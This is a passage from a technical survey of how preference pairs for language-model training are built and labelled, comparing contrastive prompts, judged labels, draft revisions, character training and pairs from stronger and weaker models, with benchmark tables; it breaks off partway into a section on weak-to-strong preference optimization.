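RLCD differs from RLAIF in how it generates responses and how it labels them. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues had LLaMA relabel RLCD's response pairs using the RLAIF instructions. They trained one student on the original source labels and another on LLaMA's labels, and GPT-4 chose between the students' outputs. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each student won, with the student trained on source labels listed first.

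| Model that wrote and judged the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 86.0 / 14.0 | 86.3 / 13.7 | 88.8 / 11.2 |
| LLaMA 30B | 54.6 / 45.4 | 47.3 / 52.7 | 36.4 / 63.6 |

The 7B model was far more reliable at writing a worse response on request than at recognising one afterwards. At 30B, labels based on how a response was generated and labels based on the model's judgement gave similar results for harmlessness and helpfulness, but judged labels were clearly better for outlines.

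For a given set of pairs, the accuracy of the source labels is fixed. It depends on how reliably the generator followed its two instructions, and a better judge doesn't change it. If the source labels are right on 80% of pairs, replacing them with the verdicts of a judge that is right 60% of the time does damage, while a judge that is right 90% of the time improves them. The 86.0% therefore reflects the weakness of a 7B judge as much as the strength of the source labels, and it can't be carried over to a developer who has a better judge. (Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical account of the trade-off between clean labels and hard examples.)

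GPT-4 was the only evaluator in this test, and the result for outlines is less certain than the others because people might not have seen the same advantage for judged labels. In the main experiment with 30B data, GPT-4 preferred the RLAIF student's outlines 64.1% of the time, whereas people slightly preferred RLCD's. GPT-4 and people agreed on only 59.0% of those pairs.

### Tests with stronger judges

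A 30B LLaMA model is a very weak judge by present standards. The closest later test to the relabelling test is by Geng and colleagues, who found that students learned about equally well from source labels and GPT-4o's labels. But their sources differed in model size, not in prompt.

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested contrasting prompts with PaLM 2-L, a stronger Google model. They trained four small reward models on each of three datasets and measured how often each model agreed with the dataset's held-out preference labels. In all 12 cases, reward models trained on RLCD pairs agreed more often than those trained on pairs judged by PaLM 2-L, by about 2 to 10.5 percentage points. The two methods used different responses, so the advantage may come from clearer contrasts between responses rather than from better labels.

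Shen and colleagues' own method sets the label before the second response is written. PaLM 2-L writes one response, then is told to make it better or worse on named qualities such as relevance or completeness. This method beat RLCD in seven of the 12 cases, tied in one and lost in four, and used about 30% more tokens. Shen and colleagues normally had a judge check the finished pairs and discard doubtful ones, but the check made little difference with a model this strong. When they skipped it in a test that mixed these pairs with human-labelled data, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on question answering and 1.2 points on general prompts, and didn't change on summaries.

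In contrast, the pairs in *West-of-N* (2024) improved reward models more than RLCD's did. Its method samples many responses to a prompt and has a preference model pick the best and the worst. But that preference model had been trained on human feedback, and for one dataset the RLCD pairs were the ones Yang and colleagues had released, which were generated with LLaMA. When Shen and colleagues ran both methods with PaLM 2-L, RLCD scored higher in all 12 cases, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The quality of the generator and the judge seems to matter more here than the choice between the two kinds of label.

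This method assumes that the developer knows which prompt produces better responses, and the developer can be wrong. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had two versions of their model answer 60,850 prompts, with two responses per prompt under a plain system prompt and two under one that also asked for extremely detailed and comprehensive answers. They expected the detailed responses to be better, but Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as judge, more often preferred the plain ones. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the plain response won on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one on 19.9%, with the rest tied. A source label favoring the detailed response would have matched the judge's verdict on only 27% of the prompts with a clear winner.

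The expectation was reasonable, because in ALMoST a careful prompt had mattered more than a fourfold difference in model size. Part of the explanation is specific to this model, which tended to skip its written reasoning because of earlier training. The judge gave the detailed responses much lower marks for complete reasoning, 1.7 against 3.0 out of 5, which suggests that the extra request made the problem worse. Without the judge, Cheng and colleagues would have trained the model to reason even less.

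They used the scores instead, but introduced a new bias by requiring the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. The prompts in their benchmark include an instruction to reply with a single letter. The model replied with only a letter 70% of the time before training on these pairs and 10% of the time afterwards.

### Ranking a revision above its draft

*On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) treats labeling a revised response as better than its draft as a special case of RLCD, in which the negative prompt is empty and the positive prompt contains the draft and asks for a better version. The two responses then share much of their text, which removes more accidental differences than RLCD's rule about wording does.

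The best-known early use of model revisions is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A model drafts a response to a provocative request, criticises the draft against a written principle, and rewrites it to address the criticism. Anthropic used the revised responses for SFT, so the drafts didn't serve as rejected responses at this stage. It then collected preference labels by having a model judge pairs of fresh responses, the procedure Yang and colleagues copied for their RLAIF comparison. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) groups Constitutional AI with Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model repeatedly improves its own output. Direct Principle Feedback later turned the draft and the revision into a preference pair.

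In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested such pairs against the alternatives. In their method, CLAIR, the student writes a draft and a stronger model makes it clearer, more correct and more engaging with as few changes as possible. (Meta had people edit responses for its Llama 3.1 models, apparently aiming for larger improvements.) In one example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The student's draft gives the number in Paris as two in one line and three in the next. The revision corrects the first figure and keeps the outline, but adds an unnecessary flourish about Paris as a culinary capital.

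D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. The student was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4-turbo wrote the revisions. The last column gives the share of distinct words or word pieces that appear in both responses.

| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of the student's draft | The draft | 43.1% |
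| Judged, student's responses | The student's response that GPT-4-turbo preferred | The student's other response | 39.1% |
| Judged, other models' responses | The preferred response in an existing dataset | A lower-rated one | 18.1% |
| Stronger over own | A fresh response from GPT-4-turbo | The student's response | 24.4% |

CLAIR and the stronger-over-own dataset both use source labels, with GPT-4-turbo writing the chosen response and the student writing the rejected one. The only difference is that in CLAIR, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response by editing the student's draft.

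The results also depend on the training loss. DPO looks only at the difference between the two responses, so it can succeed while lowering the probability of both. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed a loss called APO-zero that fixes the direction of each change:

$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = \sigma(h_r) - \sigma(h_c)$$

Here *h_c* and *h_r* are β log(π_θ/π_ref) for the chosen and rejected responses, the two terms whose difference DPO uses. Minimising this loss makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. This makes sense when the chosen response is better than what the student normally writes, as it usually is in CLAIR. A companion loss, APO-down, lowers both probabilities and suits datasets where even the chosen responses are worse than the student's own.

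CLAIR with APO-zero gave the best result of the study. The best of 18 checkpoints saved during training scored 7.65 points above the untrained student on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. The average gain across the checkpoints was 2.93 points. With the stronger-over-own pairs, the best APO-zero checkpoint scored 1.70 points below the untrained student on the same version of the benchmark. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the score by up to 2.45 points, so the harm came from the comparison rather than the responses themselves. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that a contrastive loss reinforces any difference that separates chosen from rejected responses, and two independently written responses differ in many ways unrelated to quality.

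*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes instead that stronger contrast helps mainly by improving the chosen responses. That may well be true across most datasets, but it doesn't easily explain this result, because a fresh response from GPT-4-turbo should be about as good as its light edit of a weaker model's draft. *RM-Distiller* (2026) is consistent with D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' view. It describes how reward models learn shortcuts from independently sampled pairs, which differ in length, formatting and style, and uses a teacher model to refine responses into more closely matched pairs.

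CLAIR's advantage over judged pairs is less secure. With plain DPO, judged pairs beat revised ones on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard. The pairs drawn from the student's own responses also beat CLAIR on AlpacaEval, in which a model compares responses and the scoring corrects for length, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues question how robust that test is. CLAIR also doesn't save much money, because it avoids the judging step but needs a strong model to read every draft and write a full replacement.

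### When a revision is no better than the draft

In CLAIR the reviser is much stronger than the student. Many pipelines, including Constitutional AI, have a model revise its own work, which makes it much less safe to assume that the revision is better than the original draft.

Suppose a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one on a share *a* of prompts, and a right answer into a wrong one on a share *b*. Accuracy changes by *a* − *b*. A rule that always prefers the revision labels the first group correctly and the second incorrectly, so among pairs in which exactly one answer is right, its accuracy is

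$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If revising leaves overall accuracy unchanged, *a* equals *b* and the rule does no better than chance on those pairs. If revising lowers accuracy, the rule is wrong more often than right.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) measured that change in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* They showed five language models their own earlier answers and asked them to agree or disagree. Accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. Two newer models also got slightly worse, with GPT-5.2 falling from 84.2% to 83.1% and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%. By the formula above, revised-over-draft labels from either model would be wrong more often than right when the revision changed whether the answer was correct.

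Another of their tasks was to estimate a film review's star rating. All five models did worse after revising, with squared error rising by 5% to 29%. Human annotators improved on both tasks under the same instructions. Some of the harm came from the wording of the request. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less and the harm shrank but didn't disappear. In the repeated tests, the one clear gain was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about the order of events, where it scored 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when simply answering again.

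The models could recognize some of their mistakes. On the mathematics questions, they changed wrong answers several times more often than right ones, but they often failed to find the right answer. Even after Tao and colleagues told a model that its answer was wrong, it corrected between 17% and 41% of such answers, while guessing among the three remaining options would correct 33%. More detailed critiques don't always help either. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which models kept wrong answers despite targeted critiques written with access to the correct ones, which left the drafts and revisions tied on correctness.

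Repeated revision can make answers worse. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B declined steadily over rounds of refinement, whereas taking a majority vote over a growing number of independent answers improved it. The paper suggests that a faulty draft in the prompt makes the next attempt more likely to contain the same errors. A developer who ranked later drafts above earlier ones would be training such a model to prefer drafts that are less accurate on average.

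Longer reasoning is also an unreliable sign of quality. Cheng and colleagues found that their larger model, after SFT, reached a limit of 16,384 tokens on about a quarter of benchmark questions. It had often found the right answer early, then kept repeating the Cantonese for "but wait" until it reached the limit. Their smaller model skipped its reasoning on most prompts, and preference training that restored the reasoning raised its benchmark average from 49.0 to 59.2. A rule that preferred longer reasoning would have helped the smaller model but rewarded some of the larger model's worst failures.

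Revision works better when it has a specific target. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reproduces the original Self-Refine results, in which GPT-4's refined dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first attempts, and GPT-3.5's won 63.6%. Gains on reasoning tasks were smaller. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) reports that after a few turns, vague requests to improve a text stop helping or make it worse, while targeted requests reliably change the attribute they name. Tao and colleagues also found that revision was more likely to help when a stronger model revised a weaker one's answer, as in CLAIR.

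### Training in a character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) apply source labels to personality, where "better" means closer to a written description. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one. They gave a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, the statements and an instruction to embody them, and used its responses as the chosen ones. The student, a model of 4 to 8 billion parameters, answered the same prompts without the statements, and its responses became the rejected ones. After training each student on these pairs with DPO, they used SFT to train it on about 12,000 texts it had written in character, such as biographies of itself and conversations with a copy of itself.

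The models learned their characters. To test this, Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a question in its ordinary voice, then had the trained model continue when the user asked for more. A classifier that tried to identify the character from the continuation scored 0.66 to 0.84 (where 1 is perfect) for models trained only on the preference pairs, and 0.86 to 0.95 after the SFT stage. A large part of the effect came from the pairs, and the later stage made it more robust.

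The malicious character shows that the label has little to do with quality in the usual sense. Its description calls for advice that looks helpful but misleads, so many of the chosen responses contained subtle errors. After training on these responses, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. The score fell about 2 points with the loving character and about 3 with a character devoted to human flourishing. Maiya and colleagues conclude that benign characters have little or no effect on general ability. Their figures mostly support this, but Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell about 7 points with each of the two benign characters.

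The two sources differ in both model and prompt, so the student can lower its loss by sounding like GLM 4.5 Air as well as by sounding loving or sarcastic. The written descriptions clearly matter, because the same teacher produced very different students from different descriptions. But the teacher may also explain one of the main findings. The average correlation between the three students' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving character. Maiya and colleagues attribute this to the shared character, but the students also shared a teacher. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge that identified the traits, a circularity they acknowledge. Having the teacher write the rejected responses too, without the description, would separate the two explanations. It would also satisfy RLCD's rule that the sources should differ only in the trait the developer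 wants.

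## Training on pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

In CLAIR and in character training, a model stronger than the student wrote the chosen responses. Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a student can improve even by training on pairs in which neither response is better than what it already writes, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one.

Their formal version uses a function μ(*x*, *y*) for the value of a response *y* to a prompt *x*. It states that there are natural preference pairs, with the chosen response *y_c* valued above the rejected response *y_r*, that meet two conditions. First, the chosen response is no better than the student's current level, so SFT on it would harm the student or at best leave it unchanged. Second, preference training on the pair raises the student above the level of the chosen response.

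This only requires that some such pairs exist, which a few clear cases can establish. Developers need to know how often a larger model and a smaller one from the same family produce such pairs, and whether training on them works as well as training on judged data, both of which are harder to determine.

### Testing whether the gap alone can teach

Geng and colleagues began with UltraFeedback, whose responses GPT-4 had scored. They removed every response from a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. They then used the remaining data to train the larger Llama 3.1 8B. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

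Geng and colleagues then picked a "quality" they could count exactly, the number of bold headings in a response. When a prompt asked for bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. The researchers collected responses with fixed numbers of headings, trained copies of the model on them, and counted the headings in the copies' answers to new prompts.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings afterwards |
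|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | none used | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | none used | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | none used | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the student to imitate responses with two or three headings made it write fewer headings than before. Training it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two made it write 81, although no response in those pairs had more than three. When the labels were reversed, it almost stopped using headings, and when both responses in each pair had three, the number it wrote hardly changed. The large increase therefore came from the difference between the paired responses, not from DPO in general.

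In one sample answer, nearly every word was a heading. The student learned from the pairs which way to change, but not how far. That is useful when the responses differ in correctness, which a model can't overdo, but DPO can also exaggerate an accidental difference between the two sources.

The second test varied general response quality. Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B each answered 50,000 prompts. The 8B model then trained with its own answers as chosen and the 3B model's as rejected, so no chosen response was better than what it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

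The gain of 0.4 points is small, and the score on one reasoning benchmark fell by 1.3 points. The reversed run makes the result more convincing because it used the same texts with only the labels swapped and finished 1.1 points below the run with the original labels.

### Matching a dataset that GPT-4o labelled

For the main comparison, Geng and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 after SFT but before preference training. They kept the Tülu 3 prompts, removed duplicates, and replaced the responses with ones from pairs of small models. This gave 264,806 response pairs per dataset. In each pair, they labeled the larger model's response as chosen.

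| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, labelled by GPT-4o | – | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3 data, labelled by GPT-4o | many models | 63.0 |

All three source-labelled datasets improved the student, including one whose chosen responses came from a model 11.4 points worse than the student. The dataset built from the responses of Qwen models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters worked as well as the full Tülu 3 dataset, even though GPT-4o rated Tülu 3's chosen responses higher, at 4.44 out of 5 against 3.98.

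Over a third of the total gain comes from one of the 11 benchmarks in the average, AlpacaEval 2, which relies on a judge. The score there rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Without AlpacaEval 2, the Qwen pair and the Tülu 3 data both average 66.1, up from 61.7, so the source-labelled data still matches the judged data, but its 0.4-point lead almost disappears.

The best score was also partly due to selection. After choosing the training settings, Geng and colleagues ran their best setup with five random seeds and reported the best run. Tülu 3's developers also chose the best of several seeds, so the comparison with their model is reasonably fair. The other two small-model datasets didn't get this extra search and might have come slightly closer with it.

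Relabelling the Qwen pairs with GPT-4o tests the effect of the labels alone, because the responses stay the same. The average score was 62.9, which suggests that paying for judgments would have gained nothing overall, though GPT-4o changed only about a fifth of the labels. GPT-4o's labels gave 62.4 on TruthfulQA, against 57.7 for the size rule, but did worse on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues think the lower AlpacaEval 2 score comes from GPT-4o's bias toward long answers. The student trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

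The benefit isn't limited to DPO. When they replaced it with SimPO, a related loss that needs no reference model, the average on the Qwen pair was 62.4.

### How wide the gap needs to be

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which make 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on responses from each pair, using 100,000 prompts. They measured the quality gap by having GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, then subtracting the smaller model's average from the larger one's.

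Wider gaps produced better students until the gap reached about 0.55 points, after which the results levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fitted the same trend, and its gap was wide enough to be on the plateau. This helps explain why such a cheap dataset could match it. If both datasets have all the contrast that the student can use, the better writing in one of them may add little.

The sweep also compared DPO with SFT. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more as that model got stronger. DPO helped even with weaker models, but gained little from chosen responses above the student's own level. The best DPO run with responses from the 3B model as chosen beat SFT on the 72B model's responses. (The student had already been through SFT on human and GPT-4o text, which probably left less for a second round to add.)

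The same seven models wrote all 21 datasets, so the datasets are weaker evidence of a plateau than 21 independent ones would be. Changing the quality gap means changing at least one of the generators, along with its style and typical mistakes. The gap predicts the result well within this family, but 0.55 is only a rough guide, and only for this judge and student.

Two of the pairs made the student worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the student became less likely to write either the chosen or the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does most harm when both responses are much better than the student's own, because the student is then learning to avoid good answers. The APO-zero loss from the CLAIR work directly raises the probability of the chosen response, so it would be worth trying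 as a remedy.

Training on other pairs with a positive gap has also failed. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from two ZeroSearch models, which answer questions by searching, with the 7B model's response chosen over the 3B model's. The student's score fell by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. Pairs from models trained with another framework, SSRL, led to a similar failure.

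Training on a pair of models can also improve one skill while harming another. *VisualDeltas* (2026) reports on a 7B image-reading model trained to prefer a 32B model's responses to a 7B model's. The trained model's accuracy rose by 4.15 points on questions about tables and fell by 2.99 points on visual mathematics. When the preferred responses came from a 7B model and the rejected ones from a 3B model, the gain was 0.85 points and the loss was 2.21. A single average gap per dataset would not show this difference between tasks.

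### Gaps in reasoning

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou et al., 2026) tested the idea on models that write long chains of reasoning. The student was Nemotron-8B, which solved 61.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. In the weak dataset, the chosen responses came from s1-7B, which solved 18.5%, and the rejected ones from s1-3B, which solved 4.8%. The strong dataset used responses from DeepSeek-R1, a much better reasoner. An answer checker marked its correct responses as chosen and its incorrect ones as rejected.

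DPO on the two datasets gave similar improvements in mathematics. But SFT on the chosen responses made the student worse when they came from s1-7B and better when they came from DeepSeek-R1. Geng and colleagues found the same pattern with a student much stronger than both generators.

Next they kept using s1-3B to generate the rejected responses and used increasingly strong models, up to Nemotron-49B, to generate the chosen ones. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored every response from 1 to 5 on five aspects of its reasoning. For step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before), the gap between chosen and rejected responses was 0.96 with s1-7B, 1.60 with s1-14B and 2.00 with s1-32B. The gaps in factual grounding, overall strategy, accurate calculation and freedom from padding also widened.

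As the gap between the stronger and weaker models grew, the student's mathematics scores hardly changed, but its science and programming scores rose, even though every training problem was mathematical. Lee and colleagues suggest that Nemotron-8B was already so good at mathematics that it had little room to improve, and they attribute the gains in science and programming to the wider gap.

The second explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Using a stronger model to generate the chosen responses widens the gap, but it also adds knowledge and changes the style. The judge's scale also has little room at the top. The gap in step coherence was 2.01 with Nemotron-8B and 2.08 with Nemotron-49B, although the larger model scored 77.0 on a broad knowledge test and the smaller one 57.7. Any extra benefit from the 49B model must come largely from something the judge's score doesn't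 capture.

#### Right and wrong answers

Lee and colleagues tested how much the correctness of the final answer matters by having one model, Nemotron-4B, write all the responses to 3,500 problems. They built pairs from every combination of correct and incorrect answers, then trained the student on each kind of pair. The student scored about 71.1 on mathematics before this training.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Science and knowledge score after training |
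|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09 |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63 |

In mathematics, all four versions improved the student, including the one that trained it to prefer incorrect answers over correct ones. Final scores ranged from 71.9, when both answers were incorrect, to 73.0, when the preferred answer was correct and the rejected one was incorrect. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the student learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the answer.

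When one model writes both responses and both answers are correct, nothing in the construction makes the chosen response better than the rejected one. If such pairs still improve the student, part of the gain may not come from the labels. Training on any reasoning of this kind might help a little, or the gain might come from saving the best checkpoint of each run, as Lee and colleagues did. When Geng and colleagues reversed their labels, the gain disappeared, so the labels mattered in that experiment. Reversing the labels on the s1 pairs would show whether they mattered here too.

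#### Keeping only the widest gaps

The judge's scores can also be used to select pairs. Lee and colleagues started with 16,500 pairs that preferred s1-32B's response to s1-3B's, and kept the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 with the widest gap in scores for one aspect of reasoning. With 1,000 pairs, the student gained up to 2.3 points on hard mathematics. With 5,000, it came within 0.65 points of the 60% it reached with the full set. Selecting by step coherence gave the most consistent results, but it's hard to credit that aspect in particular, because 87.1% of the top 1,000 pairs it selected were also in the top 1,000 by strategy.

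They compared these subsets with the full set and with the untrained student. A random subset of 5,000 pairs would be a better comparison, since the student may not need all 16,500. Geng and colleagues also found that part of their dataset usually worked slightly better than all of it. Selecting pairs shortens training, but the judge must first score both responses in all 16,500 pairs, a step that source labels avoid.

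### When single pairs fall short

Curci and colleagues judged the size rule much less favourably. They started with a dataset that the Allen Institute for AI had built for OLMo 2 1B, one of its open models, by having a judge rank responses from several models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of one larger model and one smaller model.

They trained OLMo 2 1B, in its version from after SFT, on both kinds of data. The judged data raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Five different generator pairs changed it by −0.14 on average:

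- Qwen3 32B over 0.6B: +0.67
- Qwen3 4B over 0.6B: +0.46
- OLMo 2 32B over 1B: −0.44
- Gemma 2 27B over 9B: −0.53
- OLMo 2 7B over 1B: −0.88

They also trained six other students, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on seven benchmarks. Training on the judged data improved all six. Training on pairs in which Qwen3 4B's response was preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's improved three of them by less than the judged data did and made the other three worse. Qwen1.5 7B lost the most, 2.99 points.

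Curci and colleagues blame shortcut features, because a fixed pair of generators repeats the same style differences throughout the dataset. If they are right, using more generators should help even without a judge, so they built a dataset from nine models of several families. Model size is a poor guide to quality across families, so they sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score and always labeled the response from the higher tier as preferred.

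The table gives the change in each student's average. For the last four students, the best single pair comes from the same five pairs.

| Student | Judged, many generators | Single pairs, average | Best single pair | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | +0.67 | not tested |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 |
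| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 |

Using more generators recovered about 34% of the shortfall for Qwen2 1.5B, 39% for Gemma 2 2B, 16% for Qwen1.5 4B and none for Mistral, compared with the average single pair. Most of the improvement was in following instructions. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit requirements such as a word limit, Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.11 points with nine generators and lost 0.05 with the average pair.

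The best single pair did better than the nine generators for two of the four students. For Mistral, two single pairs did slightly better than the judged data. Picking the best of five pairs after seeing the test scores overstates how well a single pair does. Still, these exceptions show that a single pair is not always worse, and that the choice of pair can matter as much as the number of pairs.

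Besides being more diverse, the nine-generator dataset uses mostly different models and ranks them in a different way. Curci and colleagues made a closer comparison by pooling seven of the generators they had already used in the single pairs. Qwen2 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B then had smaller gains over the average single pair, at 0.24 and 0.39 points. Mistral gained 0.35 and Qwen1.5 4B lost 0.04. Diversity probably helps, but by itself it explains only a small part of the judged data's advantage.

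### Why the results conflict

The two groups' results come closest to conflicting on OLMo 2. Geng and colleagues trained the 7B version on pairs in which the response from Qwen 2.5 3B was labeled as better than the one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The model's average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when trained on the judge-labeled OLMo 2 data. Curci and colleagues found no similar result with the 1B version.

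| | The 7B experiment | The 1B experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Student | OLMo 2 7B after SFT | OLMo 2 1B after SFT |
| Generator pairs | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Five pairs from Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 |
| Prompts | OLMo 2 preference data | OLMo 2 preference data for the 1B model |
| Loss | DPO, adjusted for length | DPO, adjusted for length |
| Pairs per update | 32 | 128 |
| Responses that ran to the length limit | Kept | Discarded |

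The choice of benchmarks can't explain the difference. Curci and colleagues used four, which cover following instructions, truthfulness and two kinds of mathematics. On the corresponding tests, the 7B student gained 6.1 points with the Qwen pair and 7.0 with the judged data. That 0.9-point gap is much smaller than the gap of almost five points for the 1B student.

Both experiments used the same loss, and the two groups tried the same values for the constant β. The prompts are also an unlikely cause. Curci and colleagues added OLMo 2 1B because the dataset's prompts suited it, and the judged responses to those prompts helped it a great deal. The quality gap is unlikely to be too narrow in every case. Curci and colleagues didn't measure it on the scale that Geng and colleagues used, but a model with 32 billion parameters should beat one with 0.6 billion by a wide margin.

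#### Students

Size alone doesn't explain why training succeeded for some students and failed for others, because three of Curci and colleagues' students had 7 or 8 billion parameters. But those three were finished chat or instruction-following models, while the students that gained a lot in Geng and colleagues' work had only been through SFT. Finished models gained little in both studies. Among them, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.4 points when trained to prefer its own answers over its sibling's, and Mistral 7B gained only 0.52 from judged data.

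The 1B student's result is still unexplained. The student had only been through SFT, and the judged data showed that it had plenty of room to improve. Neither group tested a student of this size on the other's pairs. A small model may rely more on superficial differences than a larger one, which would fit Curci and colleagues' explanation, but testing this directly would require training OLMo 2 1B and 7B on identical pairs.

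The student's relative strength could also matter. Geng and colleagues' two harmful pairs had strong rejected responses, and so did several of the pairs for OLMo 2 1B. In two of them, the rejected responses came from the finished OLMo 2 1B, which scored 67.5% on school arithmetic problems, against 51.9% for the student. Training pushed the student away from text by a better version of itself, and both pairs lowered its average. But this explanation doesn't fit Qwen2 1.5B, which had scored 53.4% on those problems and for which the same two pairs were the best of the five.

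#### Generator pairs

No generator pair appears in both studies, and the pairs differ in more than model size. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the rejected responses averaged 777 tokens and the chosen ones 709, partly because the 1.5B model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. In Curci and colleagues' Qwen3 4B pair, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time. Length alone can't explain the poor results, because Curci and colleagues' OLMo 2 pairs had no such imbalance and still did badly.

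Curci and colleagues discarded the responses that reached the length limit so that students wouldn't learn from cut-off text. This is reasonable, but it may also have made the data less useful. A response that repeats itself for hundreds of words is an obvious failure, and learning to avoid it may be one of the more valuable lessons in such data. They could test this by putting the discarded responses back.

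#### Tuning

Training on single pairs was sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Curci and colleagues first tried the same three rates for all datasets. With single pairs, the highest rate, 10⁻⁶, often did serious damage, and the lowest, 10⁻⁷, was frequently the best. Since an even lower rate might have worked better, they extended the range down to 10⁻⁸ for later runs. The results for six students on the Qwen3 4B pair come from the original range, so they may understate how well that pair works.

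They don't list the OLMo 2 1B runs among those with the original learning-rate range, so a poor learning rate is a weaker explanation there. The number of updates is another possible explanation. The 1B student took 1,000 steps on 128 pairs each, while a single pass through 100,000 pairs with 32 per step, as in Geng and colleagues' smaller runs, takes about 3,100. The total amount of data is similar, but the student in those smaller runs changes through more, smaller updates. Neither study varied the number of updates.

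The groups also selected their final settings differently. Curci and colleagues tuned on separate benchmarks, which protects against choosing a run that did well on the test by luck. For their main comparison, Geng and colleagues describe choosing the best checkpoint and then the best of five seeds, without mentioning separate benchmarks. This could inflate their scores a little, but it would hardly produce a gain of five or six points, and the judged models they compared against had also gone through selection.

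Curci and colleagues' judged dataset differs from their single pairs in both the responses and the labels, so either could explain the shortfall. Having a judge relabel the Qwen3 pairs would help to separate the two, as Geng and colleagues did by having GPT-4o relabel their own pairs. If OLMo 2 1B still failed to improve when trained on the relabelled pairs, the problem would be the responses rather than the size rule.

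### Learning from a change, or from a planted mistake

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, also use a weak model to improve a stronger one, but without ranking any responses for the stronger model. They first train the weak model on preferences, then measure how the training changed its probability for each response. The strong model learns to make a matching change:

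$$L_{\text{WSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log \frac{\pi^{\text{strong}}_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{strong}}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

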